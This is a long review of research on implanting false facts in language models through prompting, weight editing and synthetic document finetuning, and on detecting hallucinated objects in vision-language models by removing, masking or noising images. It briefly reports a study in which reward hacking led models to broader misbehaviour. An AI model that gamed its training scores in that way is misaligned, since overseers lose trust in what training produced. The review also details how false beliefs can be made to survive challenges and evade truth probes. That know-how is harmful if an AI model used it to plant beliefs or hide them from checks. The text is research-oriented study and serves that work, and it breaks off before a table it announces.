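IKE would look like the most secure method if it were tested only with reworded prompts, and the least secure if it were tested only with prompts that express doubt. The drop in the last row is probably due in part to the model deferring to the user, and one of the two doubting prompts suggested the original answer. Ma and colleagues also found that better-known facts were harder to edit robustly, as the redundancy intuition predicts.

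### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Believe It or Not*. They define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested 24 facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped them by how plausible they should be to the model.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
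| Events before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then implanted it in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) arguing for the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
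- **Mechanistic editing.** They broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table that leads from a subject to an object, and restricts the change so that it disturbs other facts as little as possible.
- **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF).** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that supported the fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, at a cost of about $80. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents and on 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made it less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

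### Use in related reasoning

A model that has only memorised a sentence may repeat it when asked but ignore it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. One egregious fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

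Prompting and SDF both led the model to use most of the implanted facts, though it used the egregious ones less reliably. A model trained on the inverse cube law took it into account when estimating the chance of finding exoplanets. AlphaEdit mostly failed this test. It often implanted one detail of a story without the rest, perhaps because a long narrative is hard to split into subjects and objects.

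An implanted belief can still have limited effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a task. It also tests whether the model rates its own reward-hacking attempts more favourably. Implanting the beliefs did not stop reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour.

### Survival under challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted facts in three main ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

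One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in reality they rejected it. When the models were warned about false information in their training, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that it had failed. In the debate, the SDF model defended the claim to the end. The prompted model defended it at first but eventually conceded that it didn't make sense.

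| | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly |
| Fact survives challenge | Often not | Seldom | Mostly, except egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe accepts it | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly, except the most egregious facts |
| Specially trained probe accepts it | No | No | All 5 later events and 3 of 5 earlier ones |

The prompted and AlphaEdit facts did not hold up, as the hypothesis predicts for content with little support. The SDF facts had much more support in the weights, and most of them held up, though egregious facts did so less consistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

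More reasoning didn't help much. Researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

A model might also give these answers because it is playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that SDF doesn't remove this worry, because researchers who know they implanted a fact must still check whether the model believes it, using much the same methods as for any other belief. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with a prompt that told the unedited model to pretend the fact was true. The prompted model did well on direct questions, but much worse when told to scrutinise its answers. It also gave the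 false answer much less often when doing so would cause harm, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. This is good evidence that SDF models aren't pretending in the way a prompted model does, though training could presumably instil a more persistent role.

### The comparison with genuine knowledge

Most of these challenges attack only the implanted falsehoods. To show that a falsehood resists challenge as well as a true fact does, the same opponent would have to argue just as hard against true facts. The opponent could also have argued better. In the published Kansas debate, it objected that such a narrow margin couldn't have had such large consequences, but never pointed out that the amendment had failed.

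In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues compared implanted falsehoods with genuine knowledge directly. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the SDF models' belief in the falsehood fell substantially. They then gave the unedited model a search result with the false account. For most types of fact, it accepted the falsehood about as often as the SDF models accepted the correction. Implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge were therefore about equally vulnerable to a document that looked authoritative. Attention models similarly repeat planted falsehoods whether or not they have learned the correct fact.

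A fragility test that relied on such documents could not have distinguished the true facts from the false ones. It would also have made both look weak, even though the implanted facts had survived four turns of argument.

### What truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the real version as false. Most facts implanted by prompting or SDF passed.

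Passing this test doesn't predict resistance, because the prompted facts passed it and then collapsed under challenge. The probe was also sensitive to format. When the statements appeared as chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice answers, it often accepted the false version even in the unedited model. (Truth probes fail under superficial rewording too.)

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The true implants served as a control, because without them the probe could identify falsehoods just by recognising traces of synthetic training. The probe detected every subtle and egregious falsehood but missed three of the five false events before the cutoff and all five after it.

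The implanted events dated after the model's training cutoff are weak evidence that a falsehood can look true inside the model. The model had no information that contradicted them, so a probe could not have found any knowledge that they were false. The real events were mostly surprising, such as the fall of Assad's government, so an uninformed model might have guessed the implanted alternatives. The unedited model did often favour them when it answered at all. The published list of implanted events also seems to include a real one, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in which Melissa Hortman died. The events dated before the cutoff are better evidence because they contradicted the training data, but there are only three of them.

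The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe flags, either. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. When the researchers examined a probe of this kind, part of its signal seemed to come from how normal or unusual a statement was, a side effect of how the documents presented the facts.

### What makes a falsehood last

How well a model learns an implanted fact depends on both the amount and the variety of training text. Implanted facts usually began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. Models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but were much worse at using the fact in related reasoning.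 This supports what the redundancy intuition implies about retrieval, but it doesn't show that variety also makes a fact harder to dislodge.

The apparent reliability of the text mattered little. It made no clear difference whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. When every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, only the egregious facts took hold less firmly. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, yet still learned from them. However, training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend prevented the fact from taking hold.

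The model's existing knowledge also matters. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in two-choice questions. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success (r² near 0.6). If the model strongly prefers the true version at first, training has to overcome that margin.

Resistance therefore depends on how a model learned a claim and how well the claim fits with what else the model learned. Truth affects resistance only indirectly, because true facts tend to agree with one another, which makes a falsehood that conflicts with many of them easier to expose. A fragility test might catch an inverse cube law, which conflicts with much of physics and which a person would probably notice anyway, but miss a golfer's invented decision, which conflicts with only a few news reports.

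In several model families, spanning 1 to 72 billion parameters, the implanted falsehoods were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones.

Comparing implanted facts with confabulations would test the hypothesis more directly, but these experiments don't do that. A researcher could invent opening dates for 100 little-known bridges, train a model on 50 of them, and ask about all 100. The model would have a known basis for 50 answers and would have to guess the others or decline to answer. The researcher could then apply the same perturbations to both groups and compare answers to which the model had assigned similar probabilities.

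### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in that field, and mixed in some true facts. They then tested the model on false facts that were not in its training data.

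The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it often cited the prompt. In a separate test, it went along with the fact in 30% of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The measure therefore counts a model as not believing the fact when it correctly names its source.

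The trained model also invented supporting details for the planted facts. When the prompt falsely claimed that Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine, the model named the business "Hanks Pottery" and placed it in Waldoboro. The prompt contained neither detail, so the model confabulated both.

Sutradhar and Roger tested resistance by asking the model whether it was sure, then telling it that authoritative sources said the opposite. It held its position more often than the original model did with the same prompt, but less often than models trained on each fact by SDF. In one conversation, the prompt gave the wrong founding year for Netflix, and the model insisted through both challenges that the date was widely documented, though it had never trained on that false claim. A model can thus learn a general habit of defending claims in its prompt, and a tester who saw only the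 answers could mistake this habit for knowledge in the weights.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate and narrowed the gap with SDF under challenge. But they acknowledge that the reward was close to the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more strongly.

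As a check that doesn't depend on the models' answers, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. Words that signal doubt, such as "false" and "incorrect", were much more common when the original model processed a false fact than when its prompt contained no fact. An SDF model showed the same sign of doubt about other falsehoods but not about the one it had learned. The prompt-trained model showed almost none for false facts in the marked field. This fits genuine acceptance, but the training may instead have taught the model to suppress doubt whenever it sees that field.

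The results may not carry over to larger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It seems to have treated the field mostly as an instruction.

### Familiar and unfamiliar statements

Dies and colleagues studied a model's existing judgements of truth rather than implanting facts. Their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), relabels statements that are neither true nor false. They asked whether the model's judgements depend on how familiar those statements are. They count a statement as familiar if the model probably encountered related names or claims in training, whether or not those claims are true.

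Usually only a model's developers can check its training data, so the researchers chose some statements that were likely to be familiar to the models and others that were likely to be unfamiliar. The familiar statements came from well-known fiction, including Roald Dahl's made-up words and the Na'vi language from *Avatar*. For the unfamiliar ones, a program generated names with realistic letter patterns, and the researchers used databases and web searches to remove any that already existed. As a check, they measured the probability that each model gave to the key words. The average was highest for real names, lower for fictional names and lowest for generated names.

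In the prompted version, they put 100 of these statements before a true one and asked whether the true one was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is

ρ = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before)

If a model accepted 1,000 true statements at first and 490 of them afterwards, it retracted 510, so ρ is 0.51. The table gives the median across the 21 models.

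| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns from real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

These rates don't necessarily mean the models lost confidence in half of what they knew. After 100 statements about invented cities, a model may assume the Indian city of Surat is also invented and answer "neither". That would count as a retraction even though the model's knowledge of Surat was intact.

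The version with probes had much smaller effects, with median retraction rates below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical statements and 0.08 for word definitions. In that version, the researchers changed only the probe's training labels, so the model's activations stayed the same. The low rates therefore show that true statements remain easy to separate from the relabelled ones, not that the model resisted a disturbance.

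The statements that models retracted are more relevant to the fragility hypothesis. Dies and colleagues grouped them by their activations and had Claude suggest what each group had in common. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme in 15 of the 21 models, technical terms in 12, and names with several meanings, such as Lima in Ohio, in 10. True statements with little support may be easier to dislodge, but this analysis is exploratory and doesn't compare retraction rates for rare and common facts. Researchers could make that comparison with SDF by implanting true facts with anywhere from 500 to 40,000 documents each and checking which ones the invented cities dislodge.

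## Removing, masking and blurring the image

An image is much easier to remove than a learned fact. A researcher can leave it out of the prompt, paint over part of it or add noise, and then check whether the model's output still includes the same objects.

Removing evidence reverses the expected result of the fragility test. The model should stop mentioning a cup that came from the photograph but still mention a spoon that came from the language prior (what the model would write from text patterns alone).

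### Questions about images that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the whole image. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions (for example, what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray) in 20 categories, and sent them to models with no image attached. GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a "mirage", their word for describing an image that nobody supplied, if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

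The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described missing images 90–100% of the time. (The rates may differ in newer models.)

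Because there was no image, any visual detail in these responses was a confabulation in the strict sense. The details also varied. GPT-5 identified a missing tissue slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, changing only the random seed. It gave many different diagnoses, and in total it reported disease much more often than normal results. The lack of an image did not stop the model from inventing diagnoses, but resampling would expose many of them, as the fragility hypothesis predicts.

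The prompts were partly responsible for this behaviour. Every question presupposes an image, and the prompt for the medical experiment stated that there was one attachment. A model may accept that premise for the same reason it discusses an invented expert. In the companies' chat apps, the models reported the missing image more often, until the researchers added a line mentioning an attachment. But a failed upload creates much the same situation, and a user who receives a confident diagnosis of melanoma has no sign that the photograph never arrived.

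### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing, and that medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without them.

These percentages include lucky guesses. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 80% of them correctly with the scans and guesses at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Accuracy above chance is a better measure, and it can be calculated for three multiple-choice benchmarks from the researchers' counts. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers cleaned the benchmarks, as explained below.

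| Benchmark (chance) | Model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
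| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

On MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 23.8 points above chance from the text alone, and the images added another 17.7. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added in every case they tested. Gemini 3 Pro's counts don't fit this on two of the three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. It was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so its lead can't come from better guessing. (It may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.)

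In one experiment, the researchers trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is evidence only about the benchmark, since a text-only model has no images to ignore. The model also had an advantage over the radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way.

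A model's accuracy without the image can also depend on whether the prompt says the image is missing. When testers told GPT-5.1 that it was missing and asked for a best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse in 23 and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if the image were there. Alternatively, an instruction to guess may lead to less careful reasoning, and they tested only one model. Either way, a tester who announces that the image is missing will underestimate how many questions the model can answer without it.

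Their remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of the questions in each benchmark and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. But B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models choose at random among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of questions, so B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark that could not be answered without images.

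The cleaning also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected by chance. This suggests that the model often chose the same wrong option with the image as without it. Those answers are probably the study's best candidates for content that survived the removal of the image because it never depended on the image.

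Phantom-0 shows that models often fail to notice a missing image, and the benchmark scores show that many questions can be answered from their text alone. Neither result shows that a model ignores an image when it has one, because a photograph of a banana and general knowledge may both support the answer "yellow". *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares responses with and without the image and labels those that may not depend on it. Because of this ambiguity, it treats the label only as a proxy. General knowledge is also sometimes the right basis for an answer. Of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 650 ask for a hypothesis or an experiment rather than what the image shows.

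### Masking the region behind a word

Removing the whole image can't separate the cup from the spoon in a single caption. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, mask only the part of the image that seems to have led to a particular word. Their method, CADMP, relies on attention weights, which measure how much each layer draws on each earlier token. The model represents the image as several hundred tokens, each covering a small patch.

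1. For the object word under test, record each layer's distribution of attention over the image patches.
2. Compute the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the previous layer's. This is the attention drift.
3. Find the largest drift, and take the attention map from the layer just before it.
4. Paint grey the 30% of the image that receives the most attention in that map.
5. Run the model on the masked image with the same preceding words, and measure how far the probability of the object word falls.
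6. Give all the drifts, the word's probability before and after masking, and the difference between them to a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

Suppose one layer gives 70% of its attention to one patch and 10% to each of three others, and the next layer gives 70% to one of those three and 10% to each of the rest. The drift is then 0.6 ln 7, or about 1.17. If masking lowers the probability of "cup" from 80% to 25% but the probability of "spoon" only from 60% to 55%, "spoon" looks ungrounded.

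Wen and colleagues tested three models on captions for photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. CADMP's AUROC was 0.874, 0.826 and 0.871, compared with 0.818, 0.742 and 0.825 for the best of six other detectors. Masking contributed little to this improvement. The table compares the parts of the method with one of those six detectors, the probability of the word without masking.

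| Model | Word's probability, no masking | Probabilities before and after masking | Attention drift only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

The second column of figures includes everything in the first, so masking added at most about 0.025, and nothing for InternVL. Nearly all of the detector's performance comes from the attention drift, which Wen and colleagues measure on the intact image, so it is a kind of instability but not a response to a perturbation. In Qwen2.5-VL, hallucinated objects had more drift in the middle layers.

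Masking the most attended region worked better than masking a random region of the same size, so the location matters somewhat. But attention does not reliably show where the evidence is. When the model writes "spoon", it may attend to the cup, so the mask covers the wrong object. A mask over 30% of the image may also leave enough of a large object visible for the model to recognise it.

Masking is also a poor test of negative answers. One of CADMP's benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. If a model correctly answers that the coffee photograph contains no spoon, the answer should stay the same whichever region we mask. A tester would have to add a spoon to the image to remove the basis for that answer.

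Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, avoided having to find the object by choosing 180 objects that they knew were in the image. They masked each object in one copy of the image and an area of the same size in another, and kept the caption fixed. The mask in the second copy, called a sham mask, shows how much of the effect comes from having a mask at all.

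In one attention head, masking the object lowered the share of attention going to the image from 0.264 to 0.206. In another, attention to the image stayed the same, but attention to the object's name rose by 0.103 and attention to the words just before it rose by 0.019. Yang and colleagues conclude that language cues can keep a model mentioning an object after the visual evidence is gone. The experiment supports this only in part, because they forced the model to process the same caption each time. The figures therefore measure where attention moved, not whether the model would still have written the word. They also selected these two heads as examples.

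The heads' opposite responses help explain why simple averages of attention detect hallucinations less well. Yang and colleagues' measure, the average share of attention on the image, detected hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier that could weight each head separately reached 0.935.

### Evidence and reliance

VisER doesn't change the image at all. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, start from Bayes' rule:

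ln p(o | image, text) = ln p(o | text) + ln [p(image | o, text) / p(image | text)]

Here o is the object's name, and the text is the prompt plus the caption so far. The last term is what the image adds. If "spoon" has a probability of 30% with the photograph and 25% without it, the image adds ln 1.2, or 0.18. If "cup" has a probability of 60% with the photograph and 2% without it, the image adds ln 30, or 3.4. A tester could measure the image's contribution by running the model twice, as Bouke does with documents. VisER estimates a similar quantity from one run, using two scores.

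The first score, visual evidence, depends on what the individual patches contain. The researchers apply the model's output layer to the activations of each patch, which gives a probability for the object's name at that patch. They add these probabilities up to get a total, M, and compute

VE = similarity × 1 / (1 + e^(−M/τ))

where the similarity compares the activations for the object's name with those at the end of the prompt, and τ is a typical value of M. The second score, visual reliance, is

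VR = S_img / (S_img + S_text)

where S_img is the similarity between the object's activations and the patches that best match its name, and S_text is the similarity between the name and the most closely related words already in the caption. If "spoon" has an S_img of 0.6 and an S_text of 0.9, then VR is 0.4. The final score is a weighted average of VE and VR, and a low score suggests a hallucination.

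Two of their examples show why one score isn't enough. Given a photograph of a bathroom with no toothbrushes, a model mentioned toothbrushes. The word suited the scene but had low visual reliance. Given a photograph of a skateboarder, it mentioned a ski. The poles and the person's posture gave the word high visual reliance, but no patch of the image contained good evidence of a ski.

VisER had the highest average AUROC of eight methods across four models, with 0.849 on COCO and 0.839 on Pascal VOC. The second-best method scored 0.813 and 0.808. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, visual evidence and visual reliance together scored 0.862, compared with 0.839 for visual evidence alone and 0.782 for visual reliance alone.

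The formulas are rougher than their names imply. M can't be negative, so the second factor in VE is always between 0.5 and 1, and an object with no evidence in any patch still keeps half of its similarity. S_text doesn't depend on the image, so a real spoon next to a coffee cup gets the same penalty as an invented one if coffee appears earlier in the caption.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also checked whether the scores depend on the image. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered VisER's AUROC from 0.862 to 0.714 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 with the 13-billion-parameter version. Shuffling the patches lowered it less, to 0.780 and 0.749 respectively. The image clearly affects the scores, but a score that measured only visual evidence would have fallen to 0.5.

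### Contrastive decoding

Researchers used the same kind of comparison to prevent hallucinations before they used it to detect them. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model processes the original image and a heavily noised copy at each step. Words that are just as likely with the noised copy probably come from the language prior, so the method makes them less likely. The score for each candidate word y is

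(1 + α) ln p(y | original image) − α ln p(y | noised image)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the photograph shows a napkin beside the coffee. The model gives "spoon" a probability of 45% with the original and 50% with the noised copy, and gives "napkin" 40% and 10%. With α = 1, the scores are −0.90 for "spoon" and 0.47 for "napkin". If these are the only two candidates, "napkin" now has a probability of about 80%.

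Later comparisons of VCD found mixed results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5. VCD raised accuracy on the hardest POPE questions about COCO images from 75.6% to 80.9%, but it also raised the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object from 48.8% to 56.3%. They used random sampling with VCD but not with the unmodified model, which may account for some of the increase in hallucinations. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, found that VCD increased the share of captions with hallucinations from 31% to 34% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 30% to 33% in LLaVA-NeXT, but lowered it from 54% to 52% in LLaVA-1.5. VCD also took about twice as long per token. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

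### Visual features that change under noise

The methods so far treat it as a bad sign when a word survives changes to the image. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) found a case where sensitivity to such changes is the problem. They added mild noise to images 50 times and measured how much each visual feature varied, where a feature is a number that the model's image encoder passes to its language model. Most features stayed stable, but about 15% varied a lot.

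They then averaged the features over the noised copies and gave the average to the language model. Hallucinations became less frequent as they averaged more copies, whichever type of noise they used. Features from a single noised copy tended to increase hallucinations, so the benefit came from the averaging.

Suppose a reflection in the coffee cup looks slightly like a spoon. A feature that responds to spoons might have an activation of 0.9 on the original photograph but vary between 0 and 0.9 across the noised copies, averaging 0.3. A feature that responds to cups might stay above 0.8 in every copy. Averaging weakens the evidence for the spoon and leaves the evidence for the cup almost unchanged, as the fragility hypothesis predicts for a perturbation that preserves content.

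This evidence comes from averages over many images, though, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the hallucinated objects in a given caption came from that image's unstable features. Averaging the features also destroys detail (a simple classifier trained on the averaged features was only about 62% accurate), and a model that receives less detail may mention fewer objects of any kind.

Liu and colleagues developed visual and textual intervention (VTI) to avoid running the encoder many times for each image. They computed the average change that masking and averaging caused in the encoder's activations for 50 example images, then added the main direction of that change to the activations for every new image. A second direction, computed from the difference between accurate and hallucinated captions, steers the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual direction alone lowered the share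 of captions with hallucinations from 51.0% to 43.2%, and both directions together lowered it to 35.8%.

It is unclear whether the visual direction is closely related to stability under mild noise. The method description refers to masking a few patches, but the experimental settings give a mask ratio of 0.99. If that means 99% of each image was hidden, the direction comes from removing almost all the visual evidence.

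Later studies also found side effects of VTI. Zhang and colleagues report that it shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from 98.7 to 80.3 words by making the model more likely to stop. Shorter captions have fewer chances to contain a hallucination. The share of captions with at least one fell by 17%, but the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell by only 10%, from 13.4% to 12.0%. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL, VTI lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 70.2 to 56.4.

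Both groups propose alternatives that remove evidence more selectively. Zhang and colleagues train a small network to change the visual features so that they affect the most likely words as a degraded image would, while leaving the other probabilities mostly unchanged. They then steer the model in the opposite direction. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with hallucinations from 48.8% to 31.0%, at an average length of 93.5 words.

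Wu and colleagues subtract the model's activations without an image from its activations with one, for the same correct caption. They remove the part of this difference that points towards guessing, which they estimate by comparing invented captions with refusals when there is no image. They add the remainder to the activations at a single layer, and only when the activations seem to be losing the visual information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with hallucinations fell from 31% to 25% and the MM-Vet score rose slightly. But the share of object mentions that were hallucinated hardly changed (8.1% before, 8.2% after), and the caption figure moved between 25% and 30% without a clear trend as they varied the strength of the addition. The fall in the caption figure for LLaVA-1.5, from 54% to 30%, is more convincing.

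### Two kinds of hallucinated object

In some experiments, models seem to keep reporting hallucinated objects without the image, while in others the hallucinations seem to depend on unstable features of the image. The type of perturbation explains part of this difference, because mild noise preserves the evidence for an object and a mask removes it.

What the test measures depends on the amount of noise. VCD works by adding so much noise that the language prior takes over, which may also be why single noised copies increased hallucinations in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If a caption stops mentioning a visible cup after noise is added, that is evidence against the original mention being grounded only if the noise was mild.

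Hallucinated objects have more than one source, which completes the explanation. If the model mentions a spoon purely because it learned to from captions about coffee, the spoon doesn't depend on the image, so mild noise should seldom remove it unless another word is almost as likely. A spoon that comes from a misread reflection should be sensitive to both perturbations, because it does depend on the image.

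| Object in the caption | Mild noise in the image | Masking the relevant region |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in plain view | Survives | Disappears |
| Spoon from the language prior | Usually survives | Survives |
| Spoon misread from a reflection | May disappear | Disappears |
| Real spoon, half hidden | May disappear | Disappears |

Masking shows that the spoon came from the language prior, and mild noise may show that the model misread the reflection. A tester who used only masking would count the model's word for the reflection as grounded, because the word does depend on that part of the picture.

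The last two rows are the same, so neither test can distinguish a misreading from a correct reading of an ambiguous image. Both words depend on a few unclear pixels, and only one happens to be right. A sharper photograph would be a better way to check whether there is a spoon.

The table is a prediction, because none of these studies applied both perturbations to the same object mentions. A researcher could do so with captions for labelled photographs. For each object mentioned, they would add noise in small steps, mask the region where the object is or seems to be, and compare the effect of the mask with that of a sham mask. Hallucinated objects should then fall into two groups, one that the model still mentions after masking and one that it stops mentioning after a little noise.

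### Context and unnatural masks

Some content is grounded in parts of the image other than the object itself. If a photograph shows a taut leash leading out of the frame, a model can reasonably infer that there is a dog. A test that requires a region containing the dog will count this inference as a hallucination. Masking the leash should remove the mention of the dog, which would show that the mention had a basis in the image. But masking a coffee cup may also remove the mention of a spoon that the model invented. The leash is much better evidence for a dog than the coffee is for a spoon, but a masking test can't show this because it measures whether content depends on a region, not how well the region supports it.

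Whether the inference is acceptable also depends on the question. "Someone is walking a dog" is useful in a caption for a blind user, but the dog is an error if the question is how many animals are visible. Object benchmarks usually don't account for this difference, because they check each mention against a list of labelled objects.

Masks can mislead in other ways. A grey rectangle is unusual in a photograph, and the model may describe it or become less certain about everything else. A mask that follows the outline of a spoon leaves a spoon-shaped patch. Filling the area with realistic background avoids both problems, but the software may add new objects or leave traces such as the spoon's shadow. Wen and colleagues compared grey, black, white and average-colour masks and found almost no difference, with AUROCs between 0.872 and 0.880. But masking contributed so little to their detector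 that the comparison is weak evidence about how much the fill affects the model's answers.

A blank image is also easy for a model to recognise. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that stopped models from answering questions about blank images. The remaining failures occurred when the image was genuine and of the right kind but was not the one in question. The trained models also refused some valid images. To test whether a diagnosis came from a particular patient's X-ray, a tester should therefore replace it with another patient's X-ray as well as with a blank image.

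## Whether fragility scores work as detectors

A detector can have a good AUROC without measuring grounding. If captions tend to begin with the obvious objects and end with guesses, a rule that flags every object after the fiftieth word will catch many of the guesses without using the image. Several recent studies looked for such shortcuts, mostly in detectors that use a single, unperturbed run of the model. The results therefore don't directly refute fragility scores, but they show which other explanations a tester has to rule out.

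### Where a word comes in the caption

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. Two of the detectors use only output probabilities, and five use activations or attention weights. The paper compares all seven with a much cruder rule, which scores an object by how late it first appears in the caption.

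The last two columns of the table are for LLaVA-1.5-13B and are explained below.

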